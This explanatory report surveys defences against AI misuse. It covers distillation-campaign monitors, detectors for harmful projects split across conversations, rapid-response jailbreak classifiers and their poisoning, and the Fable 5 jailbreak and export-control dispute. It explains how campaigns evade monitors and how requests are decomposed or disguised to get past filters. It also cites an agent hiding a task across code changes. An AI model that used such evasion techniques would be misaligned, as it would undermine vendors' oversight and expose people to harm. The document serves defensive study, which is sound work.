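At α = 1%, ln(100) is about 4.6. With D = 0.5, the wait is 4.6/0.5, or about 9 weeks. With D = 0.1, where a typical week's score is only about 1.1 times as likely under the campaign as without it, the wait is 46 weeks. An operator who blends in better therefore has more time before detection, and 46 weeks is enough for many purposes.

These waits are best cases, because the formula assumes that weeks are independent, that the campaign carries on unchanged, and that the vendor knows how scores behave both with and without it. Khilar's practical version of the test, which learns from a limited history, needed about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign. A vendor could act on the first weekly alarm instead, but false alarms accumulate. On the later data, about a quarter of the 16-week runs with no campaign produced at least one.

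An alarm is also weak evidence of motive, because the monitor responds to a group of accounts that concentrates on a subject most users neglect. Khilar designed the original score expecting machine-written questions to reveal distillation, but in development the monitor detected campaigns built on human-written mathematics questions more often (94%) than those built on generated ones (79%). When Khilar simulated an honest team running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, the direction-only version raised an alarm in all the later weeks. A vendor that automatically banned accounts on these alarms would lock out people deciding whether to buy its product.

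### From a few hundred accounts to a real vendor

The one serious weakness of the main tests is that campaign accounts made up a much larger share of accounts than they would at a large vendor. Fifty campaign accounts were between 14% and 50% of the accounts the monitor examined each week. At a vendor with 100,000 active accounts, fifty would be 0.05%.

When Khilar tested smaller shares, no version detected campaigns reliably at 2.5% or below while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. In artificial populations assembled from accounts across a whole year, detection by the size-weighted version fell from 100% to zero as the campaign's share shrank from 20% to 0.5%. But when Khilar gave the scoring step the correct fifty accounts, those accounts scored above the threshold at every share. The campaign was still distinctive, but the search had settled on some other group. Partial links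 from cards or addresses are therefore more valuable, because they give the search a starting point.

The monitor also detects less if a campaign's traffic is already present in the weeks of data used to set its thresholds, because that traffic then counts as normal. In Khilar's test, detection by the direction-only version fell from 98% to 32%, and detection by two other versions fell to almost zero. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old reference data and watching for thresholds that gradually rise. In development, a frozen reference recovered only part of the lost detection and raised the false alarm rate to about 5%.

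In one experiment, evading detection reduced what a campaign gained. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that different campaigns would have collected and tested it on school mathematics. The model answered 3.5% of problems correctly before this training. Answers from a campaign that the monitor easily detected added 10.4 percentage points, while those from the most successful campaign to escape every version of the monitor added 4.4 points, or 42% as much. These gains come from 400 test problems and two training runs, so the gap amounts to about 24 problems. A somewhat larger model that already had the skill learned what it needed from 100 questions, and disguising them did not measurably reduce the operator's gain. Distillers with capable models of their own may be closer to that case.

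Khilar also simulated a more active method, in which the vendor slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, ordinary changes in traffic can't explain a consistent match between the slowdowns and the moves. The method detected every simulated campaign that shifted work in this way, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams whose software switches accounts when one slows down. The schedule would take twelve weeks, during which the vendor would be degrading service for some paying customers.

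The study has one author and uses consumer chats from WildChat, whereas distillers mostly have reason to use the API. It uses network addresses as a rough stand-in for accounts, but several people can share an address and one person can use several. The main tests also left out accounts with fewer than ten questions a week, and a patient operator might stay below that threshold. However, Khilar recorded 184 predictions before the experiments and published all the results, including 74 failures. That is unusually candid, although outsiders can't confirm when the predictions were written. The argument for the barrier is simple and doesn't depend on WildChat, but the detection rates do, and only a vendor with real logs can check whether they hold.

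### Harmful projects split into harmless requests

In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. According to press reports cited by Brown and colleagues, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. Linking separate accounts wouldn't have helped, because the questions came from one person and had to be considered together.

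Defences that store earlier requests began in image recognition. To fool an image classifier from outside, an attacker often submits many slightly altered copies of one picture to see which alterations change the result. Brown and colleagues recount that the "stateful detection" proposed by Chen, Carlini and Wagner in 2020 compared each new picture with a window of earlier ones, and that a system called Blacklight later made the comparison faster. PRADA applied a related idea to model copying by flagging sequences of queries that were spaced differently from normal ones. In 2023 Feng and colleagues showed that attackers could beat such defences by adapting to them. The approach also relies on repetition, and the questions in a split project may have nothing in common except their purpose.

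To measure the problem for language models, Brown and colleagues needed questions that an attacker couldn't answer without a strong model's help. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused to give it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

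A weak model without safeguards then acted as the attacker. It broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a strong model and combined the answers. GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions when asked directly, and answered 1.3% correctly. When the attacker split them up, the figure rose to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the most successful conventional jailbreak. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the attacker gained real knowledge. The gains on cybersecurity were smaller, partly because models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

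Filters that read one request at a time did badly. Brown and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a filter rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, a freely available classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. After training on examples of these same attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76.

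Showing the classifier a user's recent history worked when a large share of the requests were harmful, but failed when harmful requests were rare, because the history no longer included them. Brown and colleagues therefore had the system keep up to thirty of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two judging models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained one.

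The defence had an AUC of 0.86, but when the researchers set it to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. That range held whether one request in ten was harmful or one in 4,000. This is an achievement, because flags based on single requests were almost all wrong once harmful requests became rare. But a vendor that blocked users on the defence's flags, as it was designed to do, would be wrong more than four times out of five.

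### Keeping a list of what a user has obtained

Choosing the most suspicious requests can miss the important pieces of a well-split project, because those pieces may not look suspicious when the user asks for them. Isak and Dressman designed *Magnet* (August 2026) to address this problem. Their system records what the model has produced for a user and disregards the reasons the user gave.

The first experiment tested whether splitting a project across conversations helps an attacker. It used two projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, and ran each on nine models in three ways: as one request, as a series of requests in one conversation, and as separate conversations. Each combination had twenty runs, for a total of 1,080. A run counted as a success if the results met at least half of a checklist for the project. The average success rate was 18.7% for single requests, 26% within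 one conversation and 37.4% across separate conversations. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models. The success threshold is lenient, since a phishing kit that meets only half of its checklist may not work.

In Magnet, experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, the list might contain a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. After every conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's side and marks which components it contains. The system records the result as a row of ones and zeros and combines the rows with a logical OR, so a component counts as present if it has appeared in any conversation.

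Suppose a user obtains the form on Monday, the email on Wednesday and the hosting instructions on Friday. The rows are 100, 010 and 001, and the running record goes from 100 to 110 to 111. If the vendor has set the alarm at two thirds of the list, it goes off on Wednesday. Repeated requests and harmless conversations don't change the record, and nothing is ever removed from it. An investigator can also see from the record why the system flagged the user, which would be hard with a single suspicion score.

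Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test cases, a mix of attacks, failed attacks and ordinary WildChat conversations. One alternative judged each conversation separately, and the other selected the twenty messages that most resembled known attack components and judged them together. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks detected. F1 is an average of the two that falls sharply if either is low.

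| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Twenty most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its other two scores. Most of the improvement came simply from looking across conversations. Magnet beats the twenty-message method by three points of recall, or about five attacks if half of the 336 cases were attacks.

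In Isak and Dressman's test, surrounding the attack with harmless conversations changed neither method's results much, although they had expected it to hurt the twenty-message detector. Heavy repetition had a larger effect. At the highest level they tried, the twenty-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results fluctuated at intermediate levels, and the twenty-message detector was ahead at one of them, so this is modest evidence for Magnet's design.

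Magnet's precision would not stay high in real traffic, where attackers are far rarer than in the test. It might also wrongly flag particular kinds of honest customer. A web developer may ask for a login form, a password-reset email and hosting instructions in the same week. A firm that trains its staff with fake phishing messages needs all the components of a phishing kit. Because Magnet ignores stated purposes, it relies on the model that marks the components to tell a phishing form from an ordinary one, and a good phishing form looks ordinary. Random WildChat conversations probably include few such customers, so the test is weak evidence of how often Magnet would flag them.

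It also can't detect an attack that no expert has broken into components. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, which looks for known threats and misses new ones. They tested only the two projects for which they had written lists. But a record of ones and zeros takes little space and contains none of the user's words, so a vendor could perhaps keep it after deleting the conversations. That would help with projects that last longer than the retention period, though investigators would again have no text to check.

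### Catching the project before it is finished

A monitor that recognises a split project only after it is complete can support a ban, but the user already has what he wanted. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured whether monitors flag misuse in time. They tested monitors on agents and on requests split within one conversation, which is easier than detecting requests split across conversations because the monitor can read everything in order.

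In one of Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits at message 25 to sending it. It then collects passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have no evidence behind it, and one at message 71 would be too late. The researchers gave credit only if the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In the split-request transcripts, this period typically lasted ten messages.

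They tested 17 monitor set-ups. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did very well on split requests by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.95, but that measure ignores timing. Every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm within the right period. A language model wrote the agent's side of these conversations and simulated its tools, so real transcripts may differ. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the detection rates above. Brown and colleagues also expect the defender to flag an attacker before the harmful task is complete, but their AUC doesn't measure whether the flag comes in time.

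Giving a monitor more history isn't enough to fix this. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only shown more of the earlier changes missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked how suspicious signs built up. This supports the general idea behind Magnet, though the setting was different and the attacker was the agent itself.

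The cross-conversation monitors also depend on identifying which conversations belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues assume a stable account, and Isak and Dressman assume a single user ID. An attacker who divides a project between accounts breaks both assumptions. Isak and Dressman suggest keeping the record by payment method, device or network address instead, but they haven't tested this. Honest people share these too, and Magnet's record only grows. If a vendor kept one record for everybody behind an office's network address, unrelated harmless requests from three colleagues could together look like the parts of a phishing kit.

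## How can a few examples be enough to block a whole type of attack?

The March engineers needed a defence that would stop the Portuguese translation and any other versions of the attack that people might write.

Jailbreak proliferation is a way to build a classifier for a whole type of attack from a few examples. A language model writes many variants of an observed attack, and the vendor trains the classifier on those variants together with harmless requests. The variants are meant to closely resemble the known attack, whereas automated red teaming searches for new ones.

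A jailbreak usually has a reusable part and a part that changes with each use. In the March attack, the opening paragraph was a trick that got the assistant past its refusals, and the next sentence asked for a copy of a particular bank's login page. A classifier trained on one such message might learn the wrong part and block every mention of that bank. Training it on a thousand variants that use the same trick to ask for malware, forged invoices and stolen passwords makes this less likely, because they all contain the trick but few mention the bank. The harmless requests in the training data are just as important, because a classifier trained only on attacks could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

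### One example of each strategy

Peng and colleagues produced variants by giving a language model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful goal. They asked the model to summarise the jailbreak's strategy, then write a new prompt that used the same strategy for the new goal. They also supplied the first words of its reply, because a model with safety training might otherwise refuse.

Some of the variants kept the jailbreak but lost the harmful request. One should have contained a request for bomb-making instructions, but instead contained a question about how to build a device that would warn neighbours of an emergency. A classifier trained on enough of these will learn to block the jailbreak's style, whatever the user asks for.

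RapidResponseBench, the benchmark that Peng and colleagues published in November 2024, measures how well a defence works once it has a few examples of an attack. It uses six attack strategies. One hides the request in a cipher, for example, and another gradually steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject. The defence gets between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy. One test then uses the same strategies with new harmful goals, and another uses a new variant of each strategy, such as a different cipher.

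The researchers defended three models, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a classifier that read incoming requests. To measure how the defenses affected honest users, they sent harmless requests from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Khilar later used. They compared five ways of using the variants.

| Method | How it uses the variants | Performance on unseen variants |
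|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns, and the system blocks any request that matches one | Much worse than on the same strategies |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Further training changes the input classifier itself | Best of the five |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model sorts requests by their embeddings | Much worse than on the same strategies |
| Similar examples | The classifier reads the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request | Somewhat worse |
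| Defensive suffix | The system adds a reminder to the request before the main model reads it | Sometimes better than on the same strategies |

With one example per strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. With a single example, text patterns cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect than fine-tuning did on the unseen variants.

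The reasons are probably simple. A text pattern matches particular characters, which change when an attack is translated or put into a new cipher. An embedding may capture a request's subject better than the trick the request uses. A classifier given similar examples can reason by analogy, but from only five at a time. Fine-tuning adjusts the classifier's weights using thousands of variants, so the classifier can learn features that are hard to write down as a rule. The defensive suffix reminds the main model of its principles, which can still help when the attack takes a new form.

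The number of variants made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. They repeated the examples in the smaller training sets to make every set the same size, so the improvement came from variety. More variants also roughly halved the attack success rate against text patterns and the embedding classifier, but barely improved the defensive suffix.

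Using a more capable model to write the attacks helped less consistently. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut attack success against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A stronger model may write better attacks, but it may also refuse more often to write them.

All five methods made the systems refuse more harmless requests, by margins that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. Fine-tuning increased refusals the least. After training, the researchers reset the classifier's threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their old level. They had also trained it on other WildChat requests, similar to the harmless ones in the test. Automatic filters had already removed inappropriate messages from WildChat. The test is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would rarely refuse biologists or security trainers,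 whose honest questions can look a lot like attacks.

### From the benchmark to a live product

A real attacker can try a wording, see the refusal, and change it, whereas the people who wrote the unseen variants were not trying to beat the new classifier. At a 1.3% success rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.987⁵⁰). Learning from each refusal would improve those odds, though repeated attempts would also make the attacker easier to notice. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the response method might design attacks to get around it.

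Anthropic ran a more realistic test for its May 2025 safeguards report. It took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written while attacking an early version of its live classifiers, and split them in half by date. It then trained a classifier on variants of the earlier prompts. The attack success rate on the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is better evidence than the benchmark, because the later attacks came from people who were trying hard to get through. But they wrote those attacks against the old classifier and had no chance to probe the new one and adapt. Anthropic also started from thousands of prompts, so its result supports training on variants in general more than it supports training from a single example.

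Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one or two hours. Putting it into production could take days. Anthropic says in its response plan that it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, and it allows weeks or months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. The March engineers' 30 hours would be near the fast end of the one-to-ten-day range. If they had Anthropic's tools, they would have spent most of that time on work other than training the classifier.

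Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for weapons questions would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on both how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly the company fixes them. If each took three days to fix after publication, new ones could appear at most once every 15 to 30 days for the forecast to hold. Anthropic was optimistic mainly because skilled testers had found very few.

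Rapid response also requires the vendor to recognise a successful attack afterwards, which may be the hardest step in practice. Peng and colleagues assumed the vendor could do this, and used a language model to judge which attacks had worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to do so without labelled examples of jailbreaks.

Their system starts with conversations in which an automatic check has found a harmful answer. A language model separates the reusable wording from the request inside it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the same wording, each involving a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the wording as a universal jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers.

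For the March attack, the system would keep the opening paragraph and replace the phishing request with other requests, such as ones for violence or self-harm. If the paragraph worked for all of them, the engineers would know they had a serious problem. The system would miss a paragraph that worked only for phishing. It would also miss a project split into innocent-looking pieces, because the system starts from an answer that looks harmful. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to bring possible threats to human analysts, because it makes too many mistakes to be used to retrain a classifier automatically.

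The models in RapidResponseBench date from 2024 or earlier, but newer systems are still vulnerable to jailbreaks. In tests for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, though the increase varied between systems.

### Defences that keep learning after release

A classifier can become outdated even if nobody is trying to defeat it. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

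Retraining every week solved most of this, even without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new requests as attacks or harmless, and the researchers trained its successor on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, these detectors caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as detectors retrained on human labels. The detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

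This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled slightly older ones. An attack that looks completely new can be labelled harmless, and the next detector will learn that label. The self-trained detector also couldn't reach a 0.1% false-positive rate when the first human-labelled set covered one week instead of one month. The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

Another approach treats unfamiliar requests as a warning. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that measures how far each request is from its training data and updates itself on any request that is far enough away. In tests on ten types of jailbreak, with one prompt per update, the classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though the hardest type took 38.

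Updating a model can also damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training a classifier on the new attacks: changing all its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and adding a small set of new ones. Both resulting classifiers blocked a median of 100% of the attacks. But on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, the classifier with added parameters had an F1 score of 85%, compared with 80% for the fully retrained one.

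Yang and colleagues also trained one classifier on all ten attacks in sequence, and it blocked every attack prompt in the tests. But they tested it on each attack just after training on that attack, so the result doesn't show whether it could still block the first after learning the tenth. Their harmless test prompts were in plain language. The classifier might wrongly block harmless encoded messages much more often, because it has learned from the attacks to treat unusual text as dangerous.

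*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a system in commercial use. It describes the guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. A guardrail is a classifier that customers place around their own AI products. Sangfor's staff used to label examples and retrain the guardrail by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat.

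Since April 2026, Sangfor's staff have spent about two hours on each threat, confirming it and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Software spends another three hours checking and selecting them, and training the classifier takes six. The total is 16 hours, or about 24 when the classifier needs a second stage of training.

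By June, the system had dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models had little training data. The examples they wrote in it were poor, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed rounds. The vendor in the March story should not have this problem with Portuguese, but an attacker could choose a rarer language.

Two of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, and the 16 hours don't include the time before staff noticed a threat. Ming and colleagues also mention that new versions have to pass a release review. Even so, this was a working product that repeatedly learned from attacks its previous version had let through, whereas RapidResponseBench could only simulate that process.

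Sangfor's system also prepares its harmless examples much more carefully. If an attack disguises requests in classical Chinese, the system rewrites innocent requests in classical Chinese too. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, every harmless example is also about gambling, such as a request for advice on how to stop. The classifier then has to learn what the user wants, because it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their style or subject.

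In tests, the guardrail caught 97.4% of role-play attacks before it was updated on them, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless requests in the same style. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless requests, so almost all the benefit went to honest users. For gambling, detection rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* raises the same concern about AI products in general. Products trained to resist jailbreaks may start to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. A later version of the benchmark may therefore test separately whether a system refuses because of the prompt's form or because of the harmful request inside it.

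Training a classifier only on its predecessor's mistakes can create new ones. The old guardrail missed many harmful gambling requests, so its mistakes were mostly harmful examples, and a classifier trained on those alone tends to block the whole subject. Ming and colleagues therefore added some examples that the old guardrail had judged correctly, with proportionally more from whichever group, harmful or harmless, it handled better. Without them, the false-positive rate on gambling was 8.8% instead of 1.5%.

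To prevent forgetting, Sangfor trains each version from the same original model on the examples it has kept from every round. The F1 score on the first new threat was 96.7% after the update that added it and 96.2% five updates later. The training set grows with every threat, which is manageable for a small classifier but would be very expensive for a large model.

### When attackers supply the examples

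A system that learns from attacks also gives attackers a way to influence it. Greenblatt warned in January 2024 that people might plant false reports. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack by tampering with some of the jailbreaks from which a proliferation system wrote its variants. With about 1% of the training data tainted, the resulting classifier wrongly blocked up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request. In other tests, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that carried a feature the attacker had chosen.

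They tested an openly available classifier, so the percentages may differ for a commercial one. But they attacked the same method that Peng and colleagues proposed and Anthropic uses. The tampered examples still worked as jailbreaks, so a vendor that checked only whether each reported attack worked would have accepted them.

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. The first was a language model that screened each reported jailbreak before the system wrote variants of it. It missed 10.3% of the tampered reports and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second was to train the model that writes the variants to ignore instructions hidden in the text it is given. This reduced the false-positive rate from 98% to zero in the one attack they tested it against. They expect attackers who know about either defence to find ways around it.

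Sangfor keeps people in the process partly for this reason. No update begins until a member of staff has confirmed the threat, which Ming and colleagues say makes the system hard to poison. This helps, but a person reading a working jailbreak may not notice that somebody has tampered with it. A later check could be more useful here, because it examines every generated example and rejects any with the wrong label, such as an innocent question marked as an attack. Nobody has yet shown how well that check works against someone trying to fool it.

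### Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

Before release, a vendor should test an update on attacks kept out of the training data, on older attacks, and on harmless requests that resemble both. Sangfor has a fixed rule for the first two. A new version can be released if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on every older threat has fallen by no more than five points. If the new-threat score is below 90%, the system goes back and writes new examples. Anything in between gets further training, and a person takes over after a second failure.

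The rule compares each version only with the one before, so the score on an older threat could fall by four points in every round, or 20 points over five rounds, and each version would still pass. This didn't happen in Sangfor's first six updates, but a vendor should also compare each new version with the best score any earlier version achieved on each threat.

Laboratory tests can't include every kind of honest customer, so a vendor can release a new version of a classifier gradually, as software companies often do with other changes. The vendor can first run the new version on live traffic, only recording what it would have blocked. The vendor can then turn on blocking for 1% of requests and expand from there if nothing goes wrong.

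The vendor in the earlier example gets 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them attacks, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Releasing the new classifier to 1% of traffic for a day covers a million requests and should produce about 1,000 false flags. If the new classifier doubles that number, the vendor will probably know within hours. But those million requests include only about ten attacks, and perhaps none of them uses the new method. The vendor can therefore learn a lot from a gradual release about harm to customers but very little about protection, which it has to measure on its saved attacks.

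The total can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose pharmacists send 0.01% of the requests, which is 100 of that million, and the new classifier blocks half of them. That adds 50 flags to the usual 1,000, and the daily total could easily vary by that much by chance. The vendor would notice only if it counted flags by subject. Counting by subject is also the best chance of catching a poisoned update, because a vendor is less likely to notice damage to a narrow group, as Huang and colleagues point out. Counting flags won't reveal an update that makes the classifier miss attacks, because missed attacks produce no flags.

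While a vendor gradually releases a new classifier, the attack still works wherever the classifier isn't running. Anthropic says its choice of response and timetable depend on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the fix requires and how much the fix will affect legitimate users. A vendor might reasonably take a week to release a classifier for a jailbreak that produces rude jokes. If the jailbreak gives detailed help with a weapon, the vendor should probably accept more false positives and switch the classifier on everywhere the same day.

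The vendor should decide in advance how many false positives will make it withdraw an update, and keep the previous version ready to run. Sangfor trains every version from the original model, which makes withdrawal easier because a bad version's faults don't carry over into the next one. Withdrawing an update reopens the gap it closed. A text pattern can cover part of that gap in the meantime, since patterns work well against wording already seen and engineers can remove them one at a time. In March, engineers could leave Friday's filter in place to block the English paragraph while they repaired the classifier meant to catch the Portuguese one.

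## Who decides how serious a new jailbreak is? The Fable 5 case

A vendor that rushes out a new classifier despite its false positives has already decided that the jailbreak is dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic and the American government reached opposite conclusions about how serious a jailbreak was. They had no agreed way to settle the disagreement, and Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest public model for almost three weeks.

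### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before launch. In the launch documents, Anthropic described breaking these safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

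Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the matter with US officials as part of a wider concern about what the most advanced models can do.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, explained that the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic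 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a specific frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

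It isn't clear how long Anthropic had to respond before the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Neither account says when Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. If Amazon did so on the day of the order, it is hard to argue that Anthropic was slow. If it did so the day after launch, the criticism is more reasonable, though Anthropic would probably still have left the model running because it didn't think the finding was dangerous.

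### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Anthropic privately showed the research to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told a journalist that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Her first-hand account is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

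The researchers took open-source code with published vulnerabilities and added new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and the older Opus to review it for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

Moussouris says this is "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it. She also predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence.

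Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a worse-sounding case, in which the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may well be one of the scripts Moussouris describes. A good way to test a patch is to attack the patched program and see whether the attack still works. A defender would keep the script as a test, but an attacker could try the same script on anyone who hadn't installed the patch.

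By the usual definition, this was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused to look for the flaws when asked directly but found them when asked to fix the code. Anthropic was slow to concede this. Before the order, company officials told the administration that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By 30 June the company was calling it a minor "reported bypass". Whether the technique counts as a jailbreak matters less than whether it gave anyone a dangerous ability they didn't already have.

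Anthropic tested this by giving the same material to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. An attacker therefore gained nothing from using Fable 5 on that code.

Government officials reportedly worried that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. That doesn't show how much damage the jailbreak could do, but the worry is reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters around it. If three ordinary words get past the filters on easy code, they might also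 work on hard code.

The Amazon test couldn't show whether the technique would work on flaws that take Mythos-level ability to find, because the flaws it used were already published or planted, and Anthropic called those it had reviewed "relatively simple". Running weaker models on them shows only that these flaws didn't need that level of ability. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't, then check whether "fix this code" gets Fable 5 to reveal them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post doesn't describe a test like this.

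Dozens of security experts signed an open letter on Monday 15 June asking the administration to "Free Fable". According to Moussouris, they hadn't read the Amazon paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of what the jailbreak could do. The signatories argued that models of this class are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claims for Mythos 5. They also pointed out, more convincingly, that the order did not cover Daybreak, a comparable OpenAI product.

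Amazon's finding was one of several. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that users had bypassed the restriction almost immediately. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme that tests new models against every jailbreak it has collected, found eleven that worked. Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days, according to CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card. In April, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

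Anthropic maintained throughout that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no company could release a new model. The other findings support that argument because they suggest that people who look for narrow jailbreaks can always find them. But the number of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much each one lets an attacker do.

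### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic thinks its safety margin keeps most jailbreaks from getting far. The classifiers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous.

Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and those scoring 80 or more could really help an attacker. If the vendor blocks only requests scoring 80 or more, a jailbreak that lowers scores by ten points gets a request through that would have scored 85, because it now scores 75. If the vendor blocks from 50 upwards, that request stays blocked, and the jailbreak works only on requests that would have scored between 50 and 59, which were harmless anyway. Anthropic calls a jailbreak like this minor. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 40 points would still get the dangerous request through.

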